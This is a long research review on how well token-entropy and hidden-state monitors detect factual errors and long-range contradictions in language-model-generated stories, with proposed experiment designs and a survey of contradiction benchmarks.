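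A model that answered with an old value often still had the current one in its hidden state but failed to use it. Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe to read the current value from the hidden state at the answer position, in dialogues where a user's preferences changed. When the models gave an old value, the probe assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, among 21 candidates. The limiting-case proof therefore doesn't apply to these hidden states, and a monitor that read them might find errors that don't show up in the entropy trace.

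Competition from other values seems to cause many of these errors. In one test, Guo and colleagues moved a mention of an old value, explicitly described as outdated, closer to the question without changing the wording. Qwen then answered with an old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, although GPT-4o made no such errors in either version. In another test, they shifted Llama-3.1-8B's attention away from the old values and towards the current one, which corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors and left all the initially correct answers intact.

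Newer models make similar mistakes when the history is complicated enough. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations, including ones that moved parcels between 16 slots, and asked for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's responses reached the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given the final state directly. The problem therefore persists in strong models, but few stories require this much tracking, so the result doesn't show that it is common in their fiction.

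These findings look like strong evidence for the overridden state, but they don't establish how confident the models were. Guo and colleagues don't report token entropy, and their own mathematical model allows both high and low values. In that model, a value's probability depends on its attention score $s$ and a temperature $T$. For a current value $c$ and one old value $o$:

$$\frac{P(c)}{P(o)} = e^{(s_c - s_o)/T}$$

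If the two scores are equal, each value has a probability of 50% and the entropy is 1 bit. With seven old values and equal scores, the current value has a probability of 12.5% and the entropy is 3 bits, which a monitor would easily notice. But if a single old value leads by three times the temperature, it has a probability of 95% and the entropy is 0.28 bits. An old value can therefore be chosen when entropy is high or when it is low. If the program always picks the most probable token, even a slight lead for an old value produces an error every time, so a high error rate doesn't imply high confidence.

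*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), a comparison of 39 models, describes such outputs as "confident yet incorrect" because the models rarely refused to answer. Explicit refusals made up 8.6% of failures when old information interfered with newer information, and none when new information interfered with older information. But a model can answer without expressing doubt even when its next-token distribution is evenly split, so refusal rates are weak evidence about entropy.

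Dorian's eye colour is supposed to stay the same, so the early description is right and later text interferes with it. In all 39 models, such interference did less damage than the reverse, in which an outdated value displaces a current one. Models should therefore be more likely to get a fact wrong if it changes during the story, such as who holds the sword or where a character lives, than if it is a fixed trait.

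Other work suggests that predictions can also become diffuse. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how models recall which items in a text belong together, such as a person and an object. One mechanism uses the pair's position in a list. It works poorly for pairs in the middle, where its signal spreads over neighbouring pairs and accounts for only about 20% of the model's behaviour. Two other mechanisms usually supply a sharper signal. If they also failed, the result would resemble the forgotten state, with probability spread over several candidates.

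The mixture may also change as more competing values accumulate. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), models with few updates to track made errors close to the correct value. With more updates, their answers spread over much older values and eventually included values that had never appeared. This spread is across many prompts, so it could come from divided predictions or from confident predictions that were wrong in different ways.

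The higher average entropy in Li and colleagues' error passages suggests that at least some contradictions in stories come from divided predictions, though the share is unknown. A fact is more likely to end in the forgotten state, where entropy can reveal the error, if the story mentions it only once and it has no close competitor. The overridden state is more likely if a rival value is recent or frequent, such as a second character's eye color or an outdated location. Instruction tuning probably makes the problem worse because it sharpens distributions, turning small differences in probability into large ones.

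## How well does token entropy find factual errors in long answers?

Researchers have tested entropy monitors mostly on factual errors, so these tests give the best evidence of how well entropy detects errors that lie in a particular word. Researchers can check the names and dates in a biography against outside sources, which makes it practical to label thousands of errors and calculate an AUROC, the figure missing from the work on stories. For short answers, the AUROC of token entropy is usually between 0.6 and 0.8. For long answers, it is about 0.65 to 0.75 when the model scores its own text.

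### Short answers

Villani and colleagues tested a score that combines an answer's mean and maximum token entropy, using ten models and eight question-answering datasets. For each of the 80 combinations of model and dataset, they generated 500 answers, had GPT-4.1-nano judge which were wrong, and compared the token entropies of right and wrong answers. The two distributions differed significantly in 72 combinations, and in all 80 after they removed the difference in means. Wrong answers therefore differ from right ones in the shape of the entropy distribution as well as its average.

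With so many tokens, however, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. The median difference in means was 0.19 standard deviations, which would give an AUROC of only about 0.55 for single tokens if entropies followed a normal distribution. Whole answers are easier to classify. Across datasets, the combined score's AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. The AUROC for mean entropy alone was at most about 0.02 lower, so the shape of the distribution adds little. The AUROCs were computed on the same answers that supplied the reference distribution, but this probably didn't inflate them much, since a version that didn't use the labels did equally well.

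Villani and colleagues also prove that the score's error rates fall exponentially as answers get longer, but the proof assumes that every token of a hallucinated answer comes from the altered distribution. In a story with one contradiction, only a few tokens would, and each additional consistent paragraph would make the contradiction harder to find. Villani and colleagues tested only short answers and leave long text as an open problem.

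Moslonka, Garnier and Randrianarivo (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, trained a detector on the separate contributions that make up the entropy. If $p_{k,t}$ is the probability of the $k$-th most likely token at position $t$, its contribution is $s_{k,t} = -p_{k,t}\log_2 p_{k,t}$. The detector's score for an answer of $T$ tokens is:

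$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\, s_{k,t}\Big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\gamma_k \max_t s_{k,t}$$

The first part is a weighted version of mean entropy, and the second responds to peaks. They used the 15 most likely tokens and fitted the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 8 to 24 billion parameters:

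| Test | Mean entropy | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 0.75–0.81 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Wrong answers, WebQuestions | 0.63–0.68 | 0.65–0.73 |
| Missing source page, financial report | 0.73–0.91 | 0.82–0.94 |

The learned weights helped most on the dataset they were learned from. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the detector was only modestly better than mean entropy. Moslonka and colleagues note that the detector can raise false alarms when a model's uncertainty is about wording, especially at the beginning of an answer.

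The last test is the most relevant of the three to long-range inconsistency. The models answered 50 questions about an 81-page report, with and without the page that contained the answer, and the detector had to identify the answers written without that page. This resembles the earlier case in which a program has removed paragraph 6 from a story's context. The good results suggest that entropy can often show that a model is guessing in that case, but not whether the guess is right.

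*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) uses entropy for the easier task of estimating quality over a whole group of answers. In one experiment, a simple probe learned to predict an AI judge's scores from the entropies of the most likely tokens in multi-turn chats. The chats fell into 11 categories, and the experiment tested whether the probe could recover the judge's average scores and ranking for categories left out of its training. The intended use is to decide with little effort which areas of a model's work need closer attention.

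Averaging a weak signal over many answers can make it useful for comparing groups of answers. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.7 for single answers. Under the same normal assumption as before, wrong answers then score 0.74 standard deviations higher than right ones on average. If 10% of the answers are wrong in one group and 30% in another, the groups' average scores differ by only 0.15 standard deviations, but with 1,000 answers in each group, that is about three standard errors. If the prompts don't also change entropy for other reasons, a similar method might show which kinds of prompt lead to more contradictions in stories, but it wouldn't show which sentences contain them.

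### Long answers

The most informative test on long text is by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters for long, detailed answers, which mixed correct and invented details. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web to check each entity, such as a name, date, place or citation. They counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it wrong or couldn't verify it.

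Each monitor had to rank the entities. The score for an entity was the highest score of any token in it, since the error may be in a single token, such as the last digits of a year. Obeso and colleagues compared entropy and surprisal with semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled continuations, and with two probes that they had trained to recognise hallucinated entities from the model's hidden states. One was a linear probe. The other also included LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to the model's own weights. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the 8-billion-parameter model and the second for the 70-billion-parameter one:

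| Monitor | Long answers, AUROC | Long answers, recall at 10% false alarms | Long medical answers, AUROC | TriviaQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 29% / 30% | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Surprisal | 0.76 / 0.71 | 36% / 30% | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 27% / 39% | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 59% / 65% | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 |
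| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 68% / 72% | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 |

Token entropy detected hallucinated entities in long answers much better than chance, but it missed about 70% of them at a 10% false-alarm rate. Surprisal performed about as well, probably because the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, a model almost always picks the most probable token, so high surprisal means that even the most probable token had a low probability, which also makes the entropy high.

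Entropy performed much better on TriviaQA, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of length. Obeso and colleagues kept only TriviaQA questions that the model had answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, which removes many of the difficult cases. Mean entropy reached only 0.75 to 0.81 in Moslonka and colleagues' TriviaQA test, which used other models.

The labels also contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted mistakes in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If the labels in the main test were equally unreliable, and their errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, even a perfect detector would score an AUROC of at most about 0.82. The LoRA probe scored 0.90, so either the labels in the main test are more accurate, or the probe learned some of the labeller's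 mistakes from its training data, which was labelled by the same procedure. Entropy isn't trained on the labels, so it can't gain from their mistakes in this way. The probe's true advantage may therefore be smaller than the gap in the table, though it is unlikely to disappear.

The probes' success shows that a model's hidden states contain information about factual errors that its token entropy doesn't capture. This information apparently isn't specific to the model that wrote the text. When a probe trained on one model was used to check another model's answers, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's answers. The probes therefore seem to detect implausible claims more than uncertainty in the model that wrote them.

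### Correct names can look uncertain

Entropy did considerably worse in a study by Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They built HalluEntity, a dataset of 157 biographies written by ChatGPT and split into 18,785 short segments that they call entities. Most are one or two words long, and they include ordinary words such as "he" as well as names and dates. About 15% are hallucinated. The labels come from an earlier dataset of checked facts. GPT-4o matched those facts to the text, and people corrected the result.

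ChatGPT's probabilities weren't available, so the scores came from running other models on the biographies. With Llama-3-8B, both entropy and surprisal had an AUROC of 0.57. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, entropy flagged 86% of the hallucinated entities, but only 17% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated. Flagging every entity would have given a precision of 15%. Using a larger model rarely improved the results.

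The score of 0.57 may be lower than the 0.71 to 0.74 in Obeso and colleagues' test for several reasons. ChatGPT may have been uncertain at places where Llama wasn't. Yeh and colleagues also averaged the scores over each entity instead of taking the maximum, and their entities included many words that are never labelled as wrong. HalluEntity is therefore weak evidence of how well ChatGPT's own entropy would have worked, but it is more useful for showing where token scores fail.

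Correct names can get high uncertainty scores because names are hard to predict, as the title "A Bronx Tale" did in a biography where it was accurate. Uncertainty also doesn't match where errors occur within a sentence. The hallucination rate was 9% in the first six words and 36% in the last six, while surprisal showed the opposite pattern. It was highest at the beginning, where there are many ways to continue, and too low towards the end. A threshold that ignores position will therefore flag too many words at the beginning of sentences and miss too many errors at the end.

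The best method, Focus, reached an AUROC of 0.78. It scores only keywords such as names and nouns, adjusts for how rare each word is, and adds some of the uncertainty of the earlier words the model attends to. Part of its advantage probably comes from the keyword filter, since function words count as correct in HalluEntity. Adding uncertainty from earlier words helped Focus catch errors late in a sentence that followed from earlier errors, but it also caused false alarms on correct words late in a sentence.

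Focus passes a number for uncertainty from earlier passages to later ones, but not what the earlier passages claim. In a story, this could easily backfire. The model can choose any color when it first describes Dorian's eyes, so that description may have high entropy. Focus could then pass this uncertainty on to later mentions of his eyes, whether they say "blue" or "emerald".

All five methods that Yeh and colleagues tested did badly on biographies with few hallucinations, where the best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 0.2. Contradictions in stories are much rarer than the hallucinations in these biographies.

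### Errors made with high certainty

Some factual errors are hard for any entropy monitor to catch because the model makes them with near certainty. The model may have learned something false, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) studied cases in which the model can also give the right answer. These cases are the closest factual counterpart to the overridden state, in which a model has the right value available but strongly favours another.

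The researchers asked the model each question six times. In one run it always chose the most probable token, and in the other five it sampled at a temperature of 0.5. Only questions with six correct answers counted as known. The researchers then asked the known questions again after a harmless-looking introduction. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, are taking a hard test that they only need to pass. A wrong answer in this setting is an error despite knowledge.

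They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between the probabilities of the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. Using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the number of wrong answers above it plus correct answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the errors had certainty above the threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure, so a monitor using that threshold would miss them.

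"Certain" covers a wide range of probabilities here. For the base version of Mistral-7B in the child setting, about 20% of errors exceeded the threshold probability of 0.5. A token with a probability of exactly 0.5 has an entropy of at least 1 bit, so some of these errors came with considerable uncertainty, and a stricter threshold would catch them but also raise more false alarms. The instruction-tuned version's errors are more worrying because about 20% of them had a probability of 0.9 or higher. At 0.9, the entropy can be as low as 0.47 bits, well below the average of 1.14 bits in Qwen3-30B's stories.

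The confident errors also tended to recur, so they are unlikely to be noise. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral made a confident error in at least one of the two settings, 28% had one in both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), used the same six-answer test on three base models but with a wider range of prompts, including ones that simply asked for truthful answers. The models still got 4% to 6% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under the original prompt, but the Arctic fox when told to be accurate.

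A model might answer a question correctly six times because the answer is easy to guess, not because it has stored the fact. *HACK* tested this with steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states to push it towards true answers. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should work only if the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on questions that the model had failed all six times. The difference supports the classification, although most errors of both kinds remained.

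*HACK* reports a frequency of 9% to 43% for errors that a model makes with high certainty despite knowing the answer, close to the range in the earlier paper. Both ranges come from short answers to questions that the team selected because the model could answer them, and both leave out confident errors caused by false beliefs, so neither is an estimate for ordinary text. Still, if similar proportions held for repeated details in a story, entropy would reveal many contradictions but miss a substantial minority, even with a threshold chosen for those details.

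### From wrong facts to contradictions

A contradicted detail, like a wrong entity, is a specific word or phrase. A monitor could score each mention of an eye colour by its highest token entropy, as Obeso and colleagues scored entities, so that the surrounding words don't dilute the signal. Their AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.74 are a reasonable first guess at how well this would work. They are close to the 0.63 and 0.69 estimated earlier from Li and colleagues' averages, although those estimates depend on an assumed standard deviation.

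The analogy is weaker because high entropy can have different causes in the two cases. At a birthplace in a biography, it often means that the model doesn't know the answer, whereas in a story it may only mean that the writer is free to choose. When a story repeats a detail, the right answer is already in the text, so an error means that the model failed to use it rather than never learned it. Obeso and colleagues trained their probes on conflicts with real-world facts, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly target text that contradicts a source the model has been given. A probe that has learned to recognise implausible facts may miss the error in "emerald", since emerald eyes are as plausible as blue ones.

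Even if the monitors detected contradictions as well as they detect factual errors, their precision would be much lower because contradictions are rarer. A monitor with 30% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would have 35% precision if 15% of entities are wrong, as in HalluEntity, but only about 1% on the sentences of a typical Qwen3-30B story. The best probe, with 72% recall, would reach only 2% on those sentences.

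Some factual errors have no single wrong entity. For example, the claim that a senator opposed a treaty can be false even though both the senator and the treaty are real. Obeso and colleagues call such errors relational, and their labelling procedure sometimes marked a whole clause because no single name was wrong. Many timeline conflicts have the same structure. In a story, 1983 is a plausible date for the donation of a box of books unless a character remembers it happening in the 1970s.

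Among factual errors, wrong solutions to mathematics problems are the most similar to violated totals. Obeso and colleagues scored whole solutions by their highest token entropy, which gave AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.69 for the two Llama models. But a solution works through the calculation and ends with an answer, so entropy might rise at those points. A story can report casualties in one battle after another without ever adding them up, so it may have no such points.

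These studies have no label for dropped commitments because they label only what the text states. A biography that never mentions its subject's most famous work can therefore have a perfect score.

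## What experiment would show that a local signal misses a global inconsistency?

To show that a local signal misses a long-range inconsistency, an experiment has to establish three things. First, the inconsistency is real. Second, a reader of the whole text can find it, because otherwise the error may be hard for any method to detect. Third, no use of the signal finds such inconsistencies better than chance, once the experiment has controlled for unrelated causes of high or low entropy. A single failure to flag "emerald" in paragraph 17 wouldn't establish this, because the monitor's threshold may have been too high.

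Nobody can test every possible use of a signal, so the third point can only be shown within limits. Researchers could decide in advance that an AUROC below 0.55 is useless, then show with 95% confidence that the AUROCs for a strong set of scores stay below that threshold. Finding an AUROC that doesn't differ significantly from 0.5 is not enough to show this, since a small study could easily get that result for a good monitor.

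### Matched controls

The simplest experiment compares each contradicting span with consistent spans of the same kind. For "emerald", the controls would be words at a similar point in the same story that correctly repeat an established detail, such as Kael's hair colour. ConStory-Bench comes close to this design but compares error passages with whole texts, so the higher entropy in the error passages could come from specific details in general.

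Each error's score is the share of its own controls with lower entropy, and the average score over all errors is a matched AUROC. Every comparison is within one story, so a story with high entropy throughout can't distort the result.

A matched AUROC clearly above 0.5 would be evidence for the monitor. If error passages had higher entropy than the whole text, as in ConStory-Bench, but the matched AUROC was close to 0.5 with a narrow confidence interval, that would be evidence against it. The higher entropy would then come from the kind of word and its position.

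Matching controls too closely can also hide part of the signal. If the model is uncertain about the color of Dorian's eyes, the entropy may already be high a few words before "emerald", and controls chosen for equally high entropy in those words would remove that difference. Researchers should therefore match on features of the text, such as word type, position and distance to the original fact, and never on the model's probabilities.

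### How many errors are needed

A standard approximation gives the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ from $n_e$ errors and $n_c$ controls:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_e-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A}-A^2\right) + (n_c-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-A^2\right)}{n_e\,n_c}}$$

With 200 errors, 200 controls and an AUROC of 0.60, the standard error is about 0.028 and the 95% confidence interval is 0.545 to 0.655. The interval excludes 0.5, so this sample is large enough to show that the monitor does better than chance.

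Showing that a monitor is useless takes more data. If the measured AUROC were exactly 0.50, the confidence interval would run from 0.44 to 0.56, which doesn't exclude 0.55. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 410 errors and as many controls to have an 80% chance of excluding 0.55 when the true AUROC is 0.50.

The formula assumes that the spans are independent, but errors in the same story often aren't. Resampling whole stories instead of single spans gives a more accurate interval. Matching also changes the calculation because, with one control per error, the matched AUROC is the share of pairs in which the error scores higher. For 200 pairs and an AUROC of 0.60, the standard error is 0.035. Using several controls per error reduces the standard error.

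The more consistent a model is, the more stories the experiment needs. At the error rates in ConStory-Bench, finding 200 errors would take about 330 stories from Qwen3-30B, 540 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2,200 from GPT-5. The existing Qwen3-30B stories contain over 1,200 reported errors, which would probably be enough for the matched comparison even if reviewers rejected half of those errors.

### Swapping the early fact

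A second experiment is to change only the early fact, keep every later word the same, and run the model over both versions. If Dorian has blue eyes in paragraph 6 of one version and emerald eyes in the other, any difference between the distributions in paragraph 17 must come from that edit. This tests whether the early fact affects the later distributions at all, as it must for any local monitor to detect the inconsistency.

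The comparison should focus on the words that repeat the fact, because averaging over whole texts, as Scheibner et al. and Braverman et al. do, can hide a large effect on one word.

Suppose that only "blue" and "emerald" can come next in paragraph 17, where the text says "emerald". The table shows three invented outcomes:

| Probability of "emerald" after blue eyes | Probability of "emerald" after emerald eyes | Extra entropy in the contradictory version (bits) | Extra surprisal (bits) |
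|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 4.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability stays at 0.95 in both versions, no score computed at that word can show which version contains the contradiction. The same result across many stories would be strong evidence against local monitors. If the probability moves from 0.95 to 0.05, an entropy monitor still can't detect the contradiction, but a surprisal monitor could.

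Even a change in entropy would only partly support an entropy monitor. The monitor would have to detect unusual entropy from one version alone, without the second version that the experimenter has for comparison. An extra 0.71 bits at one word could easily fall within the normal variation between words.

The swap needs two controls. The first is to mention both colours in both versions, because contextual entrainment makes "emerald" more likely later once it has appeared, whatever it describes. For example, one version could have blue eyes and an emerald cloak, and the other emerald eyes and a blue cloak. Takmaz and colleagues use the same control when they compare texts that each mention an apple and a pear, though only over three sentences. The second control is to edit an irrelevant early detail, such as the colour of a door, to measure how much the later distributions change after any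 edit.

In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025) created stories that need little change for this experiment. They used language models to divide human-written stories into three acts, choose a fact from the first act, and rewrite the story with that fact negated. They then created a plot hole by joining the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The same later acts therefore appear after the original first act, which contradicts them, and after the rewritten one, which agrees with them.

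Adding the reverse combination, which puts the rewritten first act before the original later acts, would complete the design. Sclar and colleagues mention this combination as an alternative but didn't use it. With all four combinations, each version of each act would appear once in a consistent story and once in an inconsistent one, so differences in style would cancel out. One weakness is that the rewriting can change more than one fact, since a character with a new nationality may also need a new name. Another is that people checked only the combination used in the benchmark.

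### Varying the distance

Neither experiment so far shows whether distance causes the monitor to fail. A third experiment keeps the contradiction fixed, varies the gap between the two conflicting sentences from one sentence to thousands of words, and plots the monitor's AUROC against the gap. If the AUROC starts well above 0.5 and falls to chance as the gap grows, while a checker that reads the text still finds the contradictions, this would show that the monitor misses long-range conflicts in particular. If the AUROC stays well above 0.5, that would be evidence that the monitor works at long range. If it is 0.5 even when the two sentences are adjacent, the monitor fails for some reason other than distance.

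The gap between the early description and the later passage is better varied by moving the description, while keeping the later passage in place and the total length fixed. Inserting neutral text between them would also push the later passage further into the story, where entropy may have drifted. The consistent version of each story should undergo the same changes.

Comparing different contradictions at different distances can be misleading. In *CONTRADOC*, Li, Raheja and Kumar (2023) tested GPT-4 on news articles, stories and Wikipedia texts with planted contradictions. They told it that each document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences. GPT-4 found 51% of the contradictions inside a single sentence, 63% of those up to four sentences apart, and 89% of those further apart. Distance itself probably didn't make contradictions easier to find. Li, Raheja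 and Kumar suggest that the more distant ones were of easier kinds.

The contradictions in ConStory-Bench would cause the same problem, because their average gap depends on the type of error and the model. For geographical contradictions, the average gap ranges from 19% of the story's length for a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B to 45% for GPT-4o.

Wan and Chen have already tested how distance affects a text-reading judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They inserted 120 contradictions into stories of four lengths, with the two halves of each contradiction up to about 101,000 words apart. The judge identified all 120 and classified 119 correctly. Neither story length nor distance had a detectable effect.

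This is a good standard for a local monitor, but the planted contradictions may have been easy. Because recall was 100%, the test also can't show whether distance makes detection slightly harder. Each combination of length and depth contained only ten contradictions, and finding all ten is compatible with a true recall as low as 74%.

Planted and self-produced errors need separate curves because of the selection effect. For planted errors, the experimenter has to change the early fact, since swapping only the later word leaves the entropy at that word unchanged. For self-produced errors, the experimenter can't choose the distance afterwards. A compromise is to have the model write a story up to a phrase such as "their matching", move the early description to set the distance, and then let the model continue. This requires many different stories, because every continuation of the same text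 has the same entropy at the next word. The experimenter can then test whether entropy is higher in the stories where the model picks the wrong colour.

The experiment also needs more data than estimating a single AUROC would. If 200 errors are divided equally among five distances, a fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.55 is only 1.7 standard errors. With 200 errors at each distance, the same fall is 3.9 standard errors. Using the same stories at every distance would probably make the comparison more precise.

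### A classifier trained on the whole trace

Simple scores such as the mean and maximum might miss inconsistencies that another pattern in the entropy trace would reveal. To look for such a pattern, researchers could train a flexible classifier on the entropy and surprisal at every position, without showing it the words. They would then test it on new stories and compare it with a checker that reads those stories.

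The strongest evidence available that the trace doesn't reveal the contradictions would be an upper confidence limit below 0.55 for the classifier's AUROC, combined with much better performance from the checker. A classifier that scored well above chance would be evidence in favor of the monitor, even if every simple threshold had failed.

The classifier should receive the trace in order, because a summary of a long output can hide the effect of a single word. An example is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which Villani and colleagues define as the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. In a 10,000-token story, changing one token's entropy shifts the cumulative distribution by at most 0.0001, while chance typically produces differences of about 0.01.

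A flexible classifier can also fail because it had too little training data. To check this, researchers could add an artificial 3-bit spike at one repeated detail in half of the consistent stories and train the same classifier to tell the altered stories from the rest. If it can't, its failure on real contradictions is only weak evidence that the local signal misses them.

Success can also be misleading, because the classifier may learn something other than consistency. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) distinguishes human from machine text by the prominence of entropy peaks, meaning how far they rise above their surroundings. On all four of its datasets, a relative version of this measure was highest for text that a model wrote from instructions and lowest for human text.

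In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, the stories with plot holes contain passages rewritten by GPT-4-turbo, while the consistent ones are untouched human texts, so a classifier could tell them apart by detecting the rewriting. A fairer comparison would use the fully rewritten stories as the consistent examples, after people had checked them. All versions of a story should also be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

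ContraDoc has the opposite bias. Li, Raheja and Kumar wanted natural-sounding documents, so they kept an edit only if it raised the document's perplexity by no more than 0.01 to 0.03. For an 800-token document with a perplexity of 10, the 0.03 limit allows total surprisal to rise by about 3.5 bits. That is less than the 3.9 bits of extra surprisal that one incoherent word had over its coherent counterpart in GEITje. The filter therefore removed many of the contradictions that a surprisal monitor would catch most easily, so a poor result on ContraDoc would be weak evidence against such a monitor.

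### Which texts could serve

Several collections of planted contradictions are large enough to be useful:

| Collection | Texts with and without a planted contradiction | Length | Result for a text-reading checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraDoc | 449 and 442 | 100–2,200 tokens | GPT-4: 54% accuracy |
| *Finding Flawed Fictions*, short stories | 207 and 207 | 731 words on average | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 76% accuracy |
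| *Finding Flawed Fictions*, longer stories | 97 and 103 | 2,703 words on average | o1: 61% accuracy |
| Wan and Chen's test | 120 and 24 | up to about 101,000 words between the two passages | DeepSeek-V4-Pro: 120 of 120 found |

The first three rows show accuracy at deciding whether a text contains a contradiction, where guessing would score about 50%. The models in those rows date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably do better. A current checker should be run on the same texts before anyone draws conclusions from a monitor's failure. o1 scored 61% on the longer stories, so a monitor could fail on them just because the plot holes are hard to find.

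People aren't a reliable standard either. Nine English students matched Claude's 76% on a sample of the short stories. In a sample of 75 contradictory documents from ContraDoc, human readers recognised and located 27% of the contradictions, compared with 35% for GPT-4.

Few of these texts contain long-range contradictions. Only 155 of the ContraDoc documents have contradictions more than four sentences apart, and the documents average about 38 sentences. Larger collections seem to be scarce. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no suitable dataset of documents with more than one inconsistent sentence, so for *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* they built ContraDocPaired from ContraDoc, with two such sentences in each document.

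### Problems with the labels

All these experiments depend on labels that are partly wrong. Let $p$ be the share of labelled errors that are genuine and $q$ the share of supposed controls that are in fact errors. If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's score, then:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (p - q)\,(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If the true AUROC is 0.70 but only half of the labelled errors are genuine, the observed value is about 0.60. When the controls are single sentences, $q$ is close to zero because contradictions are rare. False reports therefore reduce the AUROC much more than missed errors do, so people should check every reported error by reading both passages.

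Planted errors need checking too. In *Finding Flawed Fictions*, annotators accepted only about 70% of the plot holes that had already passed an automatic filter. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) describes 1,867 synthetic examples, most of which contain contradictions within or between documents. Two experts who reviewed a sample of the contradictory ones saw a conflict in 84 of 100 examples of the two simpler kinds, but in only 17 of 40 examples of the kind the paper calls conditional.

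When the controls are whole stories, $q$ can be much larger. Sclar and colleagues' best detector reported a continuity error in 14% of the original short stories. Some of these reports are probably false, but published fiction does contain mistakes. Dr Watson's war wound, for example, is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

Errors the checker misses can also bias the evaluation if they differ from the ones it finds. If ConStory-Checker detects contradictions more easily where the wording is odd, and odd wording tends to have high entropy, the monitor will look better than it is.

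A second, different checker can help estimate what goes undetected. Suppose one finds 60 real errors, the other finds 50, and 30 are the same. If the two work independently, there are about $60 \times 50 / 30 = 100$ errors in total, and both checkers missed about 20. If the errors found by only one checker have lower entropy than those found by both, the missed ones probably have lower entropy still. Another option is to delete the sentences the checker flags and run it again, repeating until it finds nothing more, which Tan and colleagues call redact-and-retry.

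In fiction, some contradictions are intentional. Sclar and colleagues found that models often misclassified a bluff or a character's false friendliness as a plot hole. Independent readers could label each contradiction as a mistake, intentional or unclear, and the analysis could then use only the mistakes. Or the prompt could state that Dorian's eyes are blue and never change, which would make any other colour an error. But that instruction would emphasise the fact, so the model might contradict it less often than a detail mentioned once in passing.

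## Which monitors can compare distant parts of a text, and at what cost?

The most direct way to find a long-range inconsistency is to have a language model read the distant passages and judge whether they conflict. ConStory-Checker works this way and found 55% of planted errors. A long text contains too many pairs of claims to check them all, so these systems differ mainly in how they choose which to compare. Other monitors sample several answers and compare their meanings, but this does not check whether passages within one text contradict each other.

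### Asking for a second version

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, built an early contradiction detector for encyclopedia-style descriptions. It extracts a three-part fact from a sentence, such as "He; was born; August 15, 1955". It then gives the model the text before that sentence and prompts it to write a new sentence that fills the gap in "He; was born; _". A language model compares the two sentences, explains whether they conflict, and answers yes or no. In one example, ChatGPT gave the computer scientist William T. Freeman's birth year as 1955 and then as 1960, when the correct year was 1957.

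For 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, this procedure produced a second version that contradicted the first. With ChatGPT as the judge, the detector's F1 score was about 80% across four models. The two versions belong at the same position in the description and only one of them is in the text, so the 17.7% does not measure how many sentences contradict another part of the description. Mündler and colleagues leave contradictions between different positions to future work.

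The method could still catch some long-range contradictions, because the model has the earlier text in context when it generates the second version. If "blue" was more probable in paragraph 17 but the model sampled "emerald", the second version will probably contain "blue". If "emerald" was much more probable, both versions will contain "emerald" and the detector will find no conflict. The method therefore has the same weakness as entropy in the overridden state.

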